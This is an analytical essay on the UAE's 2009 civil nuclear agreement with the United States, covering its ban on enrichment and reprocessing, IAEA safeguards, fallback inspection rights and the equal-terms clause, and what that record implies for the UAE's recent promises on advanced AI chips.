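# The UAE's 2009 nuclear pledge and what it says about the UAE's AI commitments

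## How the 2009 nuclear deal came about

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates on the Persian Gulf, the most powerful of which is oil-rich Abu Dhabi. In 2009 it signed a civil nuclear power agreement with the United States and bound itself not to enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel on its territory, the two steps in the nuclear industry that are closest to making a bomb. It then built a four-reactor power plant, Barakah, with South Korea, and runs it on imported fuel. More recently, the UAE has made promises to Washington about advanced AI chips and the data centres that house them, and its supporters cite its nuclear record as a reason to believe them. The UAE kept its demanding nuclear pledge, but how much confidence does that justify in its AI promises?

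The answer depends partly on who proposed the pledge, what the UAE gave up by making it, and what worried the Americans who had to approve it.

### Enrichment, reprocessing and the rules

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily enough to keep a chain reaction going, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. A weapon needs uranium enriched to around 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium, and more than half the work of reaching weapons grade is done by the time the uranium is enriched enough for a reactor.

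While a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and chemically separates out the plutonium and leftover uranium. The plutonium can then be used in a reactor or a weapon.

A reactor without either kind of plant is much less worrying. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, said in 2007 that one reactor "by itself means nothing", whereas a country with industrial-scale enrichment could make a bomb within months. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, a background report for lawmakers, cites that interview along with a think-tank finding that no successful weapons programme had ever relied on commercial reactors. The report also cautions that a civil programme can provide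 cover for buying equipment that a secret weapons programme needs.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) does not ban enrichment or reprocessing. Members other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, but they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Japan, one of these members, has built a reprocessing plant under inspection. The UAE joined the NPT in 1995, so in 2008 it was free to do the same.

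Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars significant US nuclear exports to a country until it has a framework agreement with Washington, known as a 123 agreement. Howard Berman, the Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at the hearing the committee published as *Nuclear Cooperation with the United Arab Emirates* (2009) that such an agreement transfers nothing by itself and that every sale still has to go through its own licensing review. The law sets non-proliferation conditions for these agreements, but it does not require a general ban on enrichment and reprocessing by the partner.

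"Gold standard" is the informal name for a 123 agreement in which the partner accepts that ban as a legal duty. Many people also use the phrase to include the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activity. The UAE was the first country to accept the ban in a 123 agreement, and the UAE Embassy still uses the label for the deal on its *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* page.

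### From a policy paper to a legal ban

The UAE's pledge not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home began as its own declared policy. The government studied its energy options during 2007 and drew up a white paper over six months, consulting the IAEA and eight governments, including those of the United States, France, Russia and China. According to MEED's *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008), the cabinet endorsed the document in March 2008, and the government published it on 20 April. In it the UAE made the pledge and committed to buying its fuel abroad under long-term arrangements. It also said it hoped to set a "new model" for countries without nuclear weapons that wanted nuclear power.

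The next day, 21 April 2008, American and Emirati officials signed a memorandum of understanding in Manama, Bahrain, that repeated the commitment. The memorandum had no legal force. The State Department valued such memoranda as a way to get specific commitments from countries new to nuclear power, and it signed similar ones with Bahrain, Jordan and Saudi Arabia soon afterwards.

Negotiators settled the text of the 123 agreement in November 2008. The Bush administration held it back from the outgoing Congress, reportedly at the UAE's request. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the UAE's foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, signed it on 15 January 2009, five days before Bush left office.

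According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., UAE Sign New Nuclear Cooperation Pact* (2009), that first version mentioned the renunciation in its preamble, through a reference to the white paper, and critics in Congress and elsewhere argued that words in a preamble might not be binding. Others read the deal more generously. On the eve of the signing, Berman had called the pledge legally binding in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Nuclear Agreement with UAE is Encouraging, But Congress Will Examine It*. World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE* reported that the United States could cancel the deal if the UAE broke the pledge.

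After Barack Obama took office, the two governments reopened the text of the agreement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) contains the papers he later sent to Congress. In one of them, a memorandum of 20 April 2009, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Energy Secretary Steven Chu told him that the purpose of reopening it was "principally to add a provision explicitly prohibiting" enrichment and reprocessing, and the facilities for them, in the UAE. The new provision became Article 7. At a hearing that October, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published as *The Proposed U.S.-UAE Agreement on Civilian Nuclear Cooperation* (2010), Vann Van Diepen, the State Department's acting head of non-proliferation, said the reopening had also produced the rule that US exports must wait until the UAE's Additional Protocol was in force. He called the changes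 very substantive but said they "weren't problematic".

That remark fits the chronology. The UAE had announced the ban a year earlier, and there is little sign that Washington had to force it to accept the substance. The reopening gave the ban legal force, including an American right to stop cooperation and demand its equipment back after a material breach.

Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg and the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, signed the revised agreement on 21 May 2009, and Obama submitted it to Congress the same day. Congress did not have to vote for it. A 123 agreement that meets all the conditions in the law can take effect after 90 days of "continuous session", which excludes longer recesses, unless both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval and that resolution becomes law. The president can veto the resolution, so an agreement is hard to block. The period ended on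 17 October. Earlier that month, the UAE had adopted Federal Law 6 of 2009, which also prohibits enrichment and reprocessing. The UAE cabinet approved the agreement on 26 October, and it entered into force on 17 December 2009, when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes.

### What each side wanted

The UAE's stated motive was electricity. Its policy paper, as World Nuclear News reported in *UAE launches nuclear policy to meet energy demand* (2008), projected that demand would grow from 15.5 gigawatts in 2008 to over 40 in 2020, with enough natural gas to meet only half of that. Officials rejected oil because burning it at home would leave less to export, and coal because it was dirtier and would have to be imported. They expected solar and wind to supply no more than 6 or 7 per cent of peak demand by 2020, even with aggressive development. Outsiders could not check much of this because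 the UAE had not published the cost and energy-use data behind it. When Representative Diane Watson asked about the missing figures at the House hearing, the State Department said only that it had requested them.

The UAE gave up enrichment when it had no early prospect of using it. The State Department's assessment for Congress found "virtually no indigenous science and technology base in the nuclear area", and the UAE expected to hire a foreign consortium to build and run its first plants. At the first signing, Rice described such technology as expensive as well as sensitive. In exchange, the UAE gained access to American suppliers, a US undertaking to work for reliable fuel supplies, advance permission to send used fuel to France or Britain, and a promise of terms no worse than its neighbours'. Perhaps its largest gain was reputational, since it could start a reactor programme across the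 water from Iran without attracting the same suspicion. The Congressional Research Service judged that the renunciation had significantly reduced proliferation concerns among many observers, including some members of Congress.

So the UAE gave up fairly little with the pledge in 2009. The sacrifice could grow over the pledge's 30-year term, as the UAE acquired nuclear engineers and its neighbours negotiated deals of their own.

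The United States wanted an example to show other governments. Both the Bush and Obama administrations called the UAE's approach a model for the region, and officials repeatedly contrasted it with Iran, which was enriching uranium in defiance of the UN Security Council. Van Diepen also told the senators that the possibility that Iran might one day have a bomb made it even more important to "lock countries into the proper path now" through binding commitments.

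The deal also had commercial value. Harold McFarlane of the Idaho National Laboratory told the same hearing that the UAE might spend about $40 billion on its nuclear programme, and that the large supplier contracts would depend on a 123 agreement. South Korea's state power company, KEPCO, won the main construction contract. The UAE was also a military partner. It let US forces use Al Dhafra air base, and in 2007 and 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of more than $19.4 billion in possible arms sales to the UAE.

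Berman also doubted that Washington could persuade other suppliers not to sell reactors to the UAE. France had signed its own nuclear agreement with the UAE in January 2008, South Korea had followed, and Gulf states could afford to buy from whomever they liked. On that view, the realistic choice was between reactors under the strictest terms yet written and reactors under another supplier's terms.

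### The doubts in Congress

Hardly anyone criticized the agreement's wording. Berman thought it was the best 123 agreement the United States had entered into. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who became one of the deal's sharper critics, said the text was good if you looked only at its "four corners". Critics were instead concerned about the port of Dubai.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, had used Dubai as a key transfer point for components. Iran also bought goods through the UAE. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said these included goods for its nuclear and missile programmes and electronics for the roadside bombs that killed American soldiers in Iraq. In February 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed a new category for countries that posed a risk of diversion, meaning that controlled goods sent there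 might reach someone the exporter had not authorised. The notice named no country, but the trade understood it to be about the UAE. Six months later the UAE adopted a stronger export-control law. By July 2010 it had still not issued the regulations to implement the law or finished staffing the office to oversee it.

Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the committee's senior Republican, sponsored a bill, H.R. 364, that would have blocked the agreement until the president certified that the UAE had improved its controls and stopped sensitive transfers to Iran. At the hearing on 8 July 2009, she pointed out that such transfers had gone on while the UAE was under an IAEA safeguards agreement, in force since 2003, and asked how anyone could be certain it would keep its new promises. The question was fair, because the UAE had been in good standing with nuclear inspectors for years while its port controls were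 weak.

Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state for arms control, did not really answer it. She replied that this was the strongest agreement on offer and that other suppliers were competing for the business. The UAE's recent conduct was better evidence for the administration's case. The UAE had helped to shut down the Khan network, and in September 2008 Otaiba had written to the Commerce Secretary listing six interdictions since June of ships bound for Iran. Berman accepted that the UAE's performance had improved markedly over two years, but Ros-Lehtinen objected that two years was a short record. Five days after the hearing, she was nonetheless an original co-sponsor of a resolution to approve the agreement.

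Senator Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, warned that a future regime could go back on the promise. He cited Iran, whose nuclear programme the United States had helped to launch before the 1979 revolution. He also got the State Department to concede in writing that if the UAE quit the agreement and sought to enrich uranium, other suppliers would have no duty to stop supplying it. The department expected the economic and political consequences to deter the UAE from doing so.

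Representative Ed Royce, a California Republican, foresaw a different problem. He said that if Washington ended up tolerating some enrichment in Iran, he would hate to be the official explaining to an Arab government why it could have no centrifuges at all. Representative James McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected on human rights grounds after a video surfaced showing a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family torturing an Afghan merchant. The State Department treated the torture case as a separate matter. Ed Markey, another Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced a resolution of disapproval on the day the agreement reached Congress, but the resolution never became law.

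### Chips and export licences

The UAE's AI promises concern goods, so they are closer to the worries about Dubai's port than to the ban on enrichment. A company needs a US export licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to the UAE. This licence is the Commerce Department's permission to send controlled goods to a named recipient on stated conditions. The UAE wants very large numbers of these chips, above all for the data-centre projects of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. In May 2025 the two governments announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework that links access to chips with promises on security and investment. Like a 123 agreement, the framework does not itself authorise any shipments, so the chips still need export licences.

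## What the UAE gave up and how inspectors check it

The 2009 agreement's legal ban on enrichment and reprocessing is a single sentence, Article 7. How far it restrains the UAE depends on the agreement's definitions, what Washington can do after a breach, when the ban ends, and whether inspectors would notice a violation.

### The ban in Article 7

Article 7 begins with a promise that the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". The agreement defines these as plants designed or used mainly for enriching uranium, reprocessing fuel, producing heavy water or making fuel that contains plutonium. The bans on heavy water and plutonium fuel plants go beyond the usual meaning of the gold standard. Heavy water matters because a reactor that uses it can run on unenriched uranium, and several countries have made weapons plutonium in such reactors.

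The UAE also promises not to engage in activities on its territory "for, or relating to," enrichment or reprocessing. That wording covers laboratory research and small trial runs, which a ban on plants alone might not. The UAE also may not change the form or content of the most sensitive materials: plutonium, uranium-233 (an artificial isotope that can also fuel a bomb), uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, and nuclear material that has been inside a reactor. It may still irradiate such material in a reactor, and may examine used fuel in a laboratory if the United States agrees.

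The UAE's agreement also includes a weaker restriction that US law requires in every 123 agreement, a right of consent. Under Article 6, the UAE needs US consent before anyone enriches or reprocesses American-supplied material, or reprocesses material made with American-supplied equipment. Article 7 applies to material of any origin, so the UAE could not enrich uranium that it bought from Kazakhstan or mined itself. If the US did consent to the enrichment of American-supplied uranium, the work would have to take place outside the UAE under the Agreed Minute, an annex that is legally part of the agreement.

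Article 12 does not affect each country's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under the NPT. Governments commonly take that right to include enrichment and reprocessing, so the article seems to conflict with the agreement's binding ban on both. *オバマ大統領がアラブ首長国連邦（UAE）との原子力協力協定を議会に上程* (2009), a Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) commentary on the agreement's submission to Congress, considered whether both governments believed the right had never included these activities or whether the UAE kept the right but gave up using it, and left the question open. JAEA also saw a contradiction between the ban and Article 4, which mentions the UAE's "voluntary decision" to forgo enrichment and reprocessing.

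The view that the UAE kept its right to enrich fits the text better. A voluntary decision can become binding through a contract, and the word "voluntary" would make little sense if the UAE had no right to enrich. If it did keep the right, the UAE conceded nothing about what the NPT allows and could start enriching once its duty under Article 7 ended.

### What follows a breach, and when the duty ends

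Under Article 13, if the UAE "materially violates" the ban, or ends or materially violates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the United States may stop cooperating and terminate its agreement with the UAE on 90 days' written notice. It may also demand the return of everything it supplied under that agreement, and any plutonium or other fissile material produced with those supplies, but it would have to pay a fair market price for what it took back.

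The United States must first consider whether the breach was deliberate. If it was not, and the UAE could correct it, the United States has to try to give the UAE a reasonable time to do so. The two governments agreed to settle disputes by negotiation or by other peaceful means that both accept, so in practice the United States, rather than a court or tribunal, would judge whether the UAE had broken the ban.

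The right of return covers only items supplied under the agreement. It would not let the United States claim a reactor that South Korea had built, though it could cover American parts inside one.

The agreement runs for 30 years, until December 2039, and neither side can leave early at will. Under Article 17, the ban continues after that for as long as American-supplied items, or fissile material produced with them, remain in the UAE or under its control, unless the two governments agree that the items are no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. American-supplied fuel cooling in a storage pool in 2045 would therefore keep the Article 7 ban in force. But an item counts as supplied under the agreement only if the receiving government has confirmed that it does. How long the ban lasts after 2039 depends on what the UAE still holds, and a future UAE government that wanted to end the ban could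 try to get rid of those items.

If the UAE started enriching, the fullest penalty Washington could impose would be to terminate the agreement and take back every item. That would also release the UAE from its treaty duty not to enrich, because nothing would remain in the country to keep Article 7 in force.

According to JAEA, no article of the agreement that Condoleezza Rice signed in January 2009 contained the renunciation. That version already let the United States stop cooperating and terminate the agreement if the UAE acquired sensitive facilities or began enriching or reprocessing, but the UAE would not clearly have broken a promise by doing so. After the agreement was reopened, the May text added a duty not to do these things, which would remain in force even if the agreement was terminated.

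### Used fuel

A country that does not reprocess still accumulates plutonium in its used fuel. The Agreed Minute gives the United States an unusual power over this material. In "exceptional circumstances of concern from a nonproliferation standpoint", the US government can require the UAE to send fissile material covered by the agreement to the United States or to a third country that both governments accept, even if the UAE has broken no rule. Negotiators modelled this power on a 1981 US agreement with Egypt.

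How much plutonium the United States could remove depends on which countries supplied the fuel and the reactor that produced it. If the UAE burned American fuel in a reactor from another supplier, the United States would have rights over a share of the resulting plutonium equal to the American share of the fuel. If a plant ran entirely on other countries' material and equipment, the United States could not remove any of its plutonium.

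The UAE asked the United States for advance permission to send used fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, because giving up reprocessing at home left it with fewer ways to get rid of the fuel. The United States agreed, partly because it preferred used fuel to leave the Middle East. The UAE must keep records of each shipment, notify Washington, and confirm in writing beforehand that the material will stay within Euratom, the European atomic energy community, under Euratom's own agreement with the United States. Either government can withdraw the permission on security grounds. Britain left Euratom in 2020, so on a plain reading of these conditions, the UAE can now send used fuel only to France.

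The UAE needed further American consent to take back any plutonium that a French plant extracted. JAEA contrasted this with Japan's agreement, in which the United States had committed to letting recovered plutonium return to Japan. The United States evidently did not expect the UAE to receive any plutonium.

### The UAE's own law and its agreements with Britain and Japan

The UAE has a second ban in its domestic law. The government's *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* (2009) prohibits designing, building, developing or operating enrichment and reprocessing plants "inside the State". The official English text uses the term "Re-Treatment", but World Nuclear News' *UAE adopts nuclear law* confirms that this means reprocessing. The law defines enrichment as raising the share of uranium-235 above 0.72 per cent, roughly its natural level, so even low enrichment is banned. The law also applies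 in the free zones, the special business areas through which much of the country's trade passes.

Anyone who breaks the law, intentionally or through negligence, faces up to a year in prison, a fine of 500,000 to 50 million dirhams (about $136,000 to $13.6 million), or both. Those penalties might deter a company, but they would hardly restrain the state, because its rulers can replace one decree-law with another. Unlike the 123 agreement, the law has no expiry date, so it will still be in force in 2040 unless the UAE repeals it. But its ban is narrower than Article 7's, because it does not cover heavy water, plutonium fuel or research done without a plant.

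Other suppliers asked for less than the United States did. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2011), which Britain and the UAE signed in November 2010, mentions the UAE's policy paper in its preamble but contains no general ban on enrichment or reprocessing. The UAE needs British consent to reprocess British-supplied material or to enrich it to 20 per cent or more. Under that rule alone, the UAE could enrich British-supplied uranium to reactor grade without asking Britain.

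Japan went further in 2013. The *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United Arab Emirates* bans anyone from enriching or reprocessing Japanese-supplied material, or material derived from it, anywhere within the UAE's jurisdiction. The accompanying *Agreed Minutes* treat any breach of this ban as a material violation of the agreement. They allow the material to be enriched or reprocessed outside the UAE, with Japan's consent if it has to cross a border. But this ban, too, applies only to the material it names, so it would not stop the UAE from enriching uranium from elsewhere.

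Of these agreements, only the American one makes the UAE's general renunciation a duty owed to another country. If that agreement lapsed, the UAE would still have its own law and declared policy. *The UAE Nuclear Energy Policy*, a page by the state nuclear company ENEC, still lists forgoing domestic enrichment and reprocessing as part of that policy.

### Four hard cases

The ban on a centrifuge plant in Abu Dhabi is clear enough. Some other activities come close to the edge of it.

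Uranium conversion takes place before and after enrichment. One plant turns uranium oxide into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and another turns the enriched gas back into oxide for fuel. The agreement treats conversion as separate from enrichment and does not list conversion plants as sensitive facilities. Article 4 allows the United States to send the UAE low-enriched uranium for conversion, so the UAE could clearly turn enriched gas into oxide. It is less clear whether the UAE could make the gas from natural uranium. The gas is mainly used to feed enrichment plants, and Washington could argue that producing it is an activity "relating to" enrichment even if the UAE exported all of it. In its 2008 policy paper, the UAE government went further than the agreement and said it would stay out of all fuel-cycle work except the management and disposal of waste. It could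 change that policy without breaking the agreement.

"Making low-enriched fuel" can mean enriching uranium or fabricating fuel from uranium that is already enriched. Article 7 and the UAE's law both forbid enriching natural uranium to reactor grade. The agreement allows the UAE to press imported low-enriched uranium into pellets and load them into metal rods, because the only fuel factories it counts as sensitive are those for plutonium-bearing fuel. It defines low-enriched as anything under 20 per cent, so the UAE could also make the more highly enriched fuel that some newer reactor designs require, as long as the enriched uranium came from abroad.

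A UAE company could also buy a share of an enrichment plant in another country, because Article 7 and the domestic law forbid only facilities and activities within UAE territory. Iran made such an investment in the 1970s, when it took an indirect stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Inside the UAE’s Nuclear Program* reported that the UAE would enrich uranium outside its territory, but this seems to be a misreading, because the law contains no such plan and the 0.72 per cent figure that the newspaper treated as a condition is only a definition. The UAE would need American consent to enrich American-supplied uranium abroad. Any centrifuge research it did at home would probably break Article 7, but its engineers could learn the technology while working abroad without breaking it. This is perhaps the largest gap, since the UAE could build up expertise during the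 agreement and keep it afterwards.

The last case is a plant on UAE soil that foreigners own and run. Article 7 bars the UAE government from possessing such facilities or engaging in such activities, and the agreement elsewhere distinguishes governments from the companies under their jurisdiction. Read very literally, Article 7 might not cover a foreign consortium's plant. Washington would surely reject that reading, and the UAE's law prohibits such plants on its territory anyway, whoever owns them.

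### From a near-exemption to full inspections

The IAEA inspects the UAE under a safeguards agreement that the country signed in December 2002 and brought into force on 9 October 2003. Under such agreements, a state declares all its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and reports changes. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. At a power plant, they count fuel assemblies, check their serial numbers, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of fuel between visits. The UAE's nuclear regulator runs the country's accounting system, and licence holders must report missing or stolen material without delay.

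For years the UAE did hardly any of this, because it had a small-quantities protocol. This exemption for countries with almost no nuclear material suspends most of the detailed rules until the country has more than one kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium. The protocol partly answers Ileana Ros-Lehtinen's objection that sensitive goods had reached Iran while the UAE was under safeguards. Those safeguards were mostly suspended, and even when fully applied they cover nuclear material rather than machine parts passing through a port.

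The IAEA's board tightened the standard exemption in 2005, but by 2009 the UAE had not accepted the new version. The old version limits inspectors so much that the agency can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion about countries that use it (IAEA, 2025). The Agreed Minute therefore required the UAE to end its exemption before the United States licensed any exports under the agreement, even if the UAE still had no nuclear material.

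The exemption has ended, but it is unclear exactly when. An IAEA statement published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the UAE's cancellation of it among the changes since a conference session in 2019. A formal cancellation that late would be hard to reconcile with the order of events set out in the Agreed Minute. However, the exemption would have lapsed automatically once the UAE held more than a kilogram of enriched uranium, and a single reactor's first load of fuel contains many tonnes, so the formal cancellation may simply have come afterward.

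### What the Additional Protocol adds

Ordinary safeguards are good at showing whether declared material is where it should be, but much weaker at finding a secret plant. The IAEA learned this in 1991, when it discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme alongside its inspected sites. The agency wrote the Additional Protocol in response.

The IAEA's board approved the UAE's protocol on 3 March 2009, and the UAE signed it on 8 April. It entered into force on 20 December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then, the 123 agreement had been in force for a year. It was the first such agreement to bar US nuclear exports until the protocol was in force.

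That condition gave the UAE a commercial reason to ratify the protocol. Its 2007 export-control law had no such condition, and still lacked implementing regulations in mid-2010. A single comparison cannot prove that the condition explains the different outcomes, since an export-control office takes longer to build than a protocol takes to ratify. But it is a reason to look at what Washington requires before it issues licences for chips, as well as for reactor parts.

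The standard text of the protocol requires a state to tell the IAEA about much more than its nuclear material. The state must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its nuclear plans for the next ten years and its fuel-cycle research, including research that involves no uranium. It must also declare any workshops that make centrifuge parts and similar equipment, and report exports of specialised nuclear goods. IAEA analysts compare these declarations with satellite images, trade records and published research to look for inconsistencies.

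Inspectors can then visit, normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site and want to enter another building there, two hours' notice is usually enough. They may not use these visits as a routine check of everything the state has declared, and the state can shield commercial or security secrets as long as the inspectors still get answers.

Inspectors can also take environmental samples by wiping a wall, bench or ventilation duct with a cotton cloth and having a laboratory examine the dust. Enrichment releases microscopic particles whose mix of isotopes does not occur in nature, and these are very hard to clean away. A few particles can show that someone enriched uranium in a building, and to roughly what level, long after the equipment has been removed.

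The UAE Mission to the UN (2025) told other NPT members that the protocol is "indispensable" for credible assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear material.

### What inspectors could miss

The protocol works best when the IAEA already knows where to look. A small centrifuge hall can resemble an ordinary warehouse, and a swipe sample provides no evidence about a building that no inspector has entered. Sampling air, water and soil across a region might help, but the agency's board must approve the technique before inspectors can use it. Tips from national intelligence services have started several of the best-known investigations.

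A team could design centrifuges on computers, make parts in an undeclared workshop or study weapon designs without touching nuclear material, so the work would leave no uranium dust for inspectors to find. The state is supposed to declare some of these activities, but inspectors would have trouble telling if it didn't. The protocol also wouldn't necessarily reveal goods that traders move through the country, because its export reports cover what a state supplies to others. A. Q. Khan's network moved goods through Dubai in this way.

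IAEA inspections are also limited because the agency enforces the UAE's duties under the NPT, which allows enrichment. People who praise the UAE's inspection record tend to overlook this. If the UAE built an enrichment plant, declared it and opened it to inspectors, the agency would have no grounds to object. The United States would have to object that the UAE had broken Article 7. The Agreed Minute helps by requiring the UAE to let the IAEA share safeguards information with the United States on request.

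### The IAEA's findings

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every country it inspects. The weaker conclusion is that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The stronger one, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material did, which means that inspectors saw no diversion and no sign of anything undeclared. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 countries with ordinary safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force that year. Of these, 75 received the broader conclusion and 61 only the weaker one.

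The UAE was among the 75. Aletihad's *UAE maintains IAEA’s Broader conclusion for 3rd consecutive year* (2025), which carries a report by the state news agency WAM, describes the 2024 result as the third in a row. The article understates the result by calling it a finding about declared material. The run began with the result for 2022, more than a decade after the protocol took effect. The IAEA often needs years to reach this conclusion about a country, and a long wait is not a sign of wrongdoing.

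The IAEA's broader conclusion is good evidence, from inspectors rather than the UAE itself, that the UAE has no secret nuclear programme. It is less direct evidence that the UAE is complying with Article 7, because a country can receive the conclusion while running an enrichment plant, as Japan regularly has. Compliance can still be inferred, because the UAE has declared no enrichment or reprocessing plant and the IAEA has found no indication of a hidden one.

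A country can lose the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. In its conclusions for 2025, the IAEA again withheld it from Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material, although they found no indications of a proliferation concern, according to an EU statement to the agency's board published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The UAE now faces a milder version of this problem. In June 2026 the agency's director general told the board that conflict in the Gulf was harming the safeguards system and that a drone strike on 17 May had damaged an electrical installation at Barakah (IAEA, 2026).

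### If the IAEA stopped inspecting

The 2009 negotiators also planned for a lapse in IAEA safeguards. If the United States or the UAE learns that the agency is not applying them, for any reason, the two governments must consult at once and set up a replacement that gives equivalent assurance. Until they have a satisfactory arrangement with the IAEA, the United States can review the design of relevant facilities, require records and reports, and send its own inspectors, who can take measurements and install monitoring devices. The UAE can reject individual inspectors, but not unreasonably, and it can insist that its own officials accompany the inspectors. A third country could take part if the UAE approved.

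Britain's and Japan's agreements with the UAE also have fallback clauses. Under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, if the UAE refused replacement safeguards, it would have to let Britain take back anything Britain had supplied, with compensation. The agreement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs requires immediate talks and then equivalent safeguards.

None of these arrangements would fully replace the IAEA. The specific rights the United States would gain cover only American-supplied items and material produced with them, and the British and Japanese clauses are similarly limited. American inspectors could account for American fuel at Barakah, but they would have no clear right to demand entry to an unmarked building elsewhere in the country.

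## The clause promising the UAE terms as good as its neighbours'

The UAE accepted a legal ban on enrichment and reprocessing, and so risked a neighbour later getting a more generous deal from Washington. The equal-terms clause, the last paragraph of the Agreed Minute, was meant to protect it against this. The United States promises that the UAE's terms will be no worse than those of other Middle Eastern countries. If they become worse, the UAE can ask for talks about changing its agreement. The clause does not let the UAE lift the ban unilaterally, although some accounts suggest that it does.

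### What the United States promised

In the text printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, the United States "confirms" that the "fields of cooperation, terms and conditions" it gives the UAE "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of certain other countries. The clause places a duty only on the United States, and the UAE's neighbours are not parties to the agreement. The Congressional Research Service described the clause as setting minimum standards for later US agreements in the region. That fairly describes its likely effect, since any concession to a neighbour gives the UAE grounds to ask for the same, but the clause does not legally limit what the United States may offer a neighbour.

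The fields of cooperation include reactor development, fuel supply, training and the management of used fuel. "Terms and conditions" is a broader phrase, and "scope and effect" suggests comparing how two agreements work in practice as well as how they are worded. The clause is less clear about whether to compare them item by item or as whole packages. Washington might prefer packages, because it could then argue that an advantage the UAE already has, such as its advance permission to send used fuel to Europe, offsets a neighbour's freedom to enrich. The item-by-item reading, which favours the UAE, is stronger because the clause also mentions "improved terms", which points to particular provisions.

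The comparison covers any other "non-nuclear-weapon State in the Middle East". The agreement does not define the Middle East, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises is there, so every other country in the region qualifies, including Israel. President Trump dropped the long-standing US opposition to South Korean enrichment in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), but that gave the UAE no claim under the clause because South Korea is outside the region.

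Finally, the neighbour must have received its better terms "in a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement", which in American practice means a 123 agreement. The clause must mean an agreement with the United States, although it does not specify who gives the neighbour its terms and, read very literally, might also cover an agreement between, say, Egypt and Russia. The rest of the clause is written on the assumption that the United States made the other agreement and can supply its details, and President Obama's letter to Congress referred to terms that "the United States may accord".

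The text also doesn't specify whether a neighbour's terms count from the day it signs its agreement or only once the agreement is in force. The clause refers to terms "agreed" with another state, which could support the signing date. The later date seems more sensible, because Congress can still block a signed agreement.

### From a request to an amendment

If the UAE's terms fall behind, the procedure is as follows:

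1. The UAE asks the United States for details of the neighbour's better terms. Washington has no duty under the clause to volunteer them.
2. The United States provides "full details", but only as far as its own laws and its agreements with the neighbour allow. This limit could matter with the 2026 US–Saudi agreement, which has two confidential side letters.
3. If the UAE asks for consultations, the United States must consult it about "the possibility of amending" the agreement so as to restore equal terms.
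4. The two governments agree on an amendment, or they do not. Under Article 14, any change needs the consent of both.

Article 14 lets either government request a review of the agreement at any time, for reasons that include regional developments and the UAE's energy needs. The UAE could ask to reopen the ban even if no neighbour had received better terms. The equal-terms clause strengthens such a request by giving the UAE a right to information, a standard for judging its treatment, and an American promise to cite.

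The scope of the amendment would depend on what the UAE wanted to do. To enrich foreign uranium in foreign-made centrifuges, it would need relief from Article 7. To enrich American-supplied uranium at home, it would also need to change the part of the Agreed Minute that requires this to be done abroad. Using American enrichment technology would require further changes, because Articles 3 and 4 prohibit the United States from transferring it under the agreement. The UAE would also have to change its own 2009 nuclear law.

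The State Department's 2009 assessment noted that the Atomic Energy Act requires a proliferation assessment for each "new or amended" agreement, so the amendment would then go through much the same process as the original agreement, including Congress's 90-day review. The 90 days start again if Congress ends its final session before the review is over.

Removing the ban would not by itself force a vote in Congress. The Act requires approval by joint resolution only when the president exempts an agreement from one of its nine non-proliferation requirements, and a general ban on enrichment is not among them. An amended agreement could take effect without a vote as long as it kept the required American veto over enriching American-supplied uranium. Congress could still pass a law attaching conditions to exports. The Arms Control Association points out that Congress did this with China, making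 export licences depend on a certification that China was meeting non-proliferation conditions.

### If Washington refused

The clause promises the UAE terms as good as its neighbours', but the only remedy it provides is consultation. The UAE could argue that "shall be no less favorable" obliges the United States to restore equality, and that consultation is only the means of doing so. The United States could reply that the clause covers the possibility of unequal terms and requires only talks about an amendment. The American reading fits the text better, particularly alongside Article 14. The United States would still have to consult in good faith and could hardly refuse to discuss an amendment.

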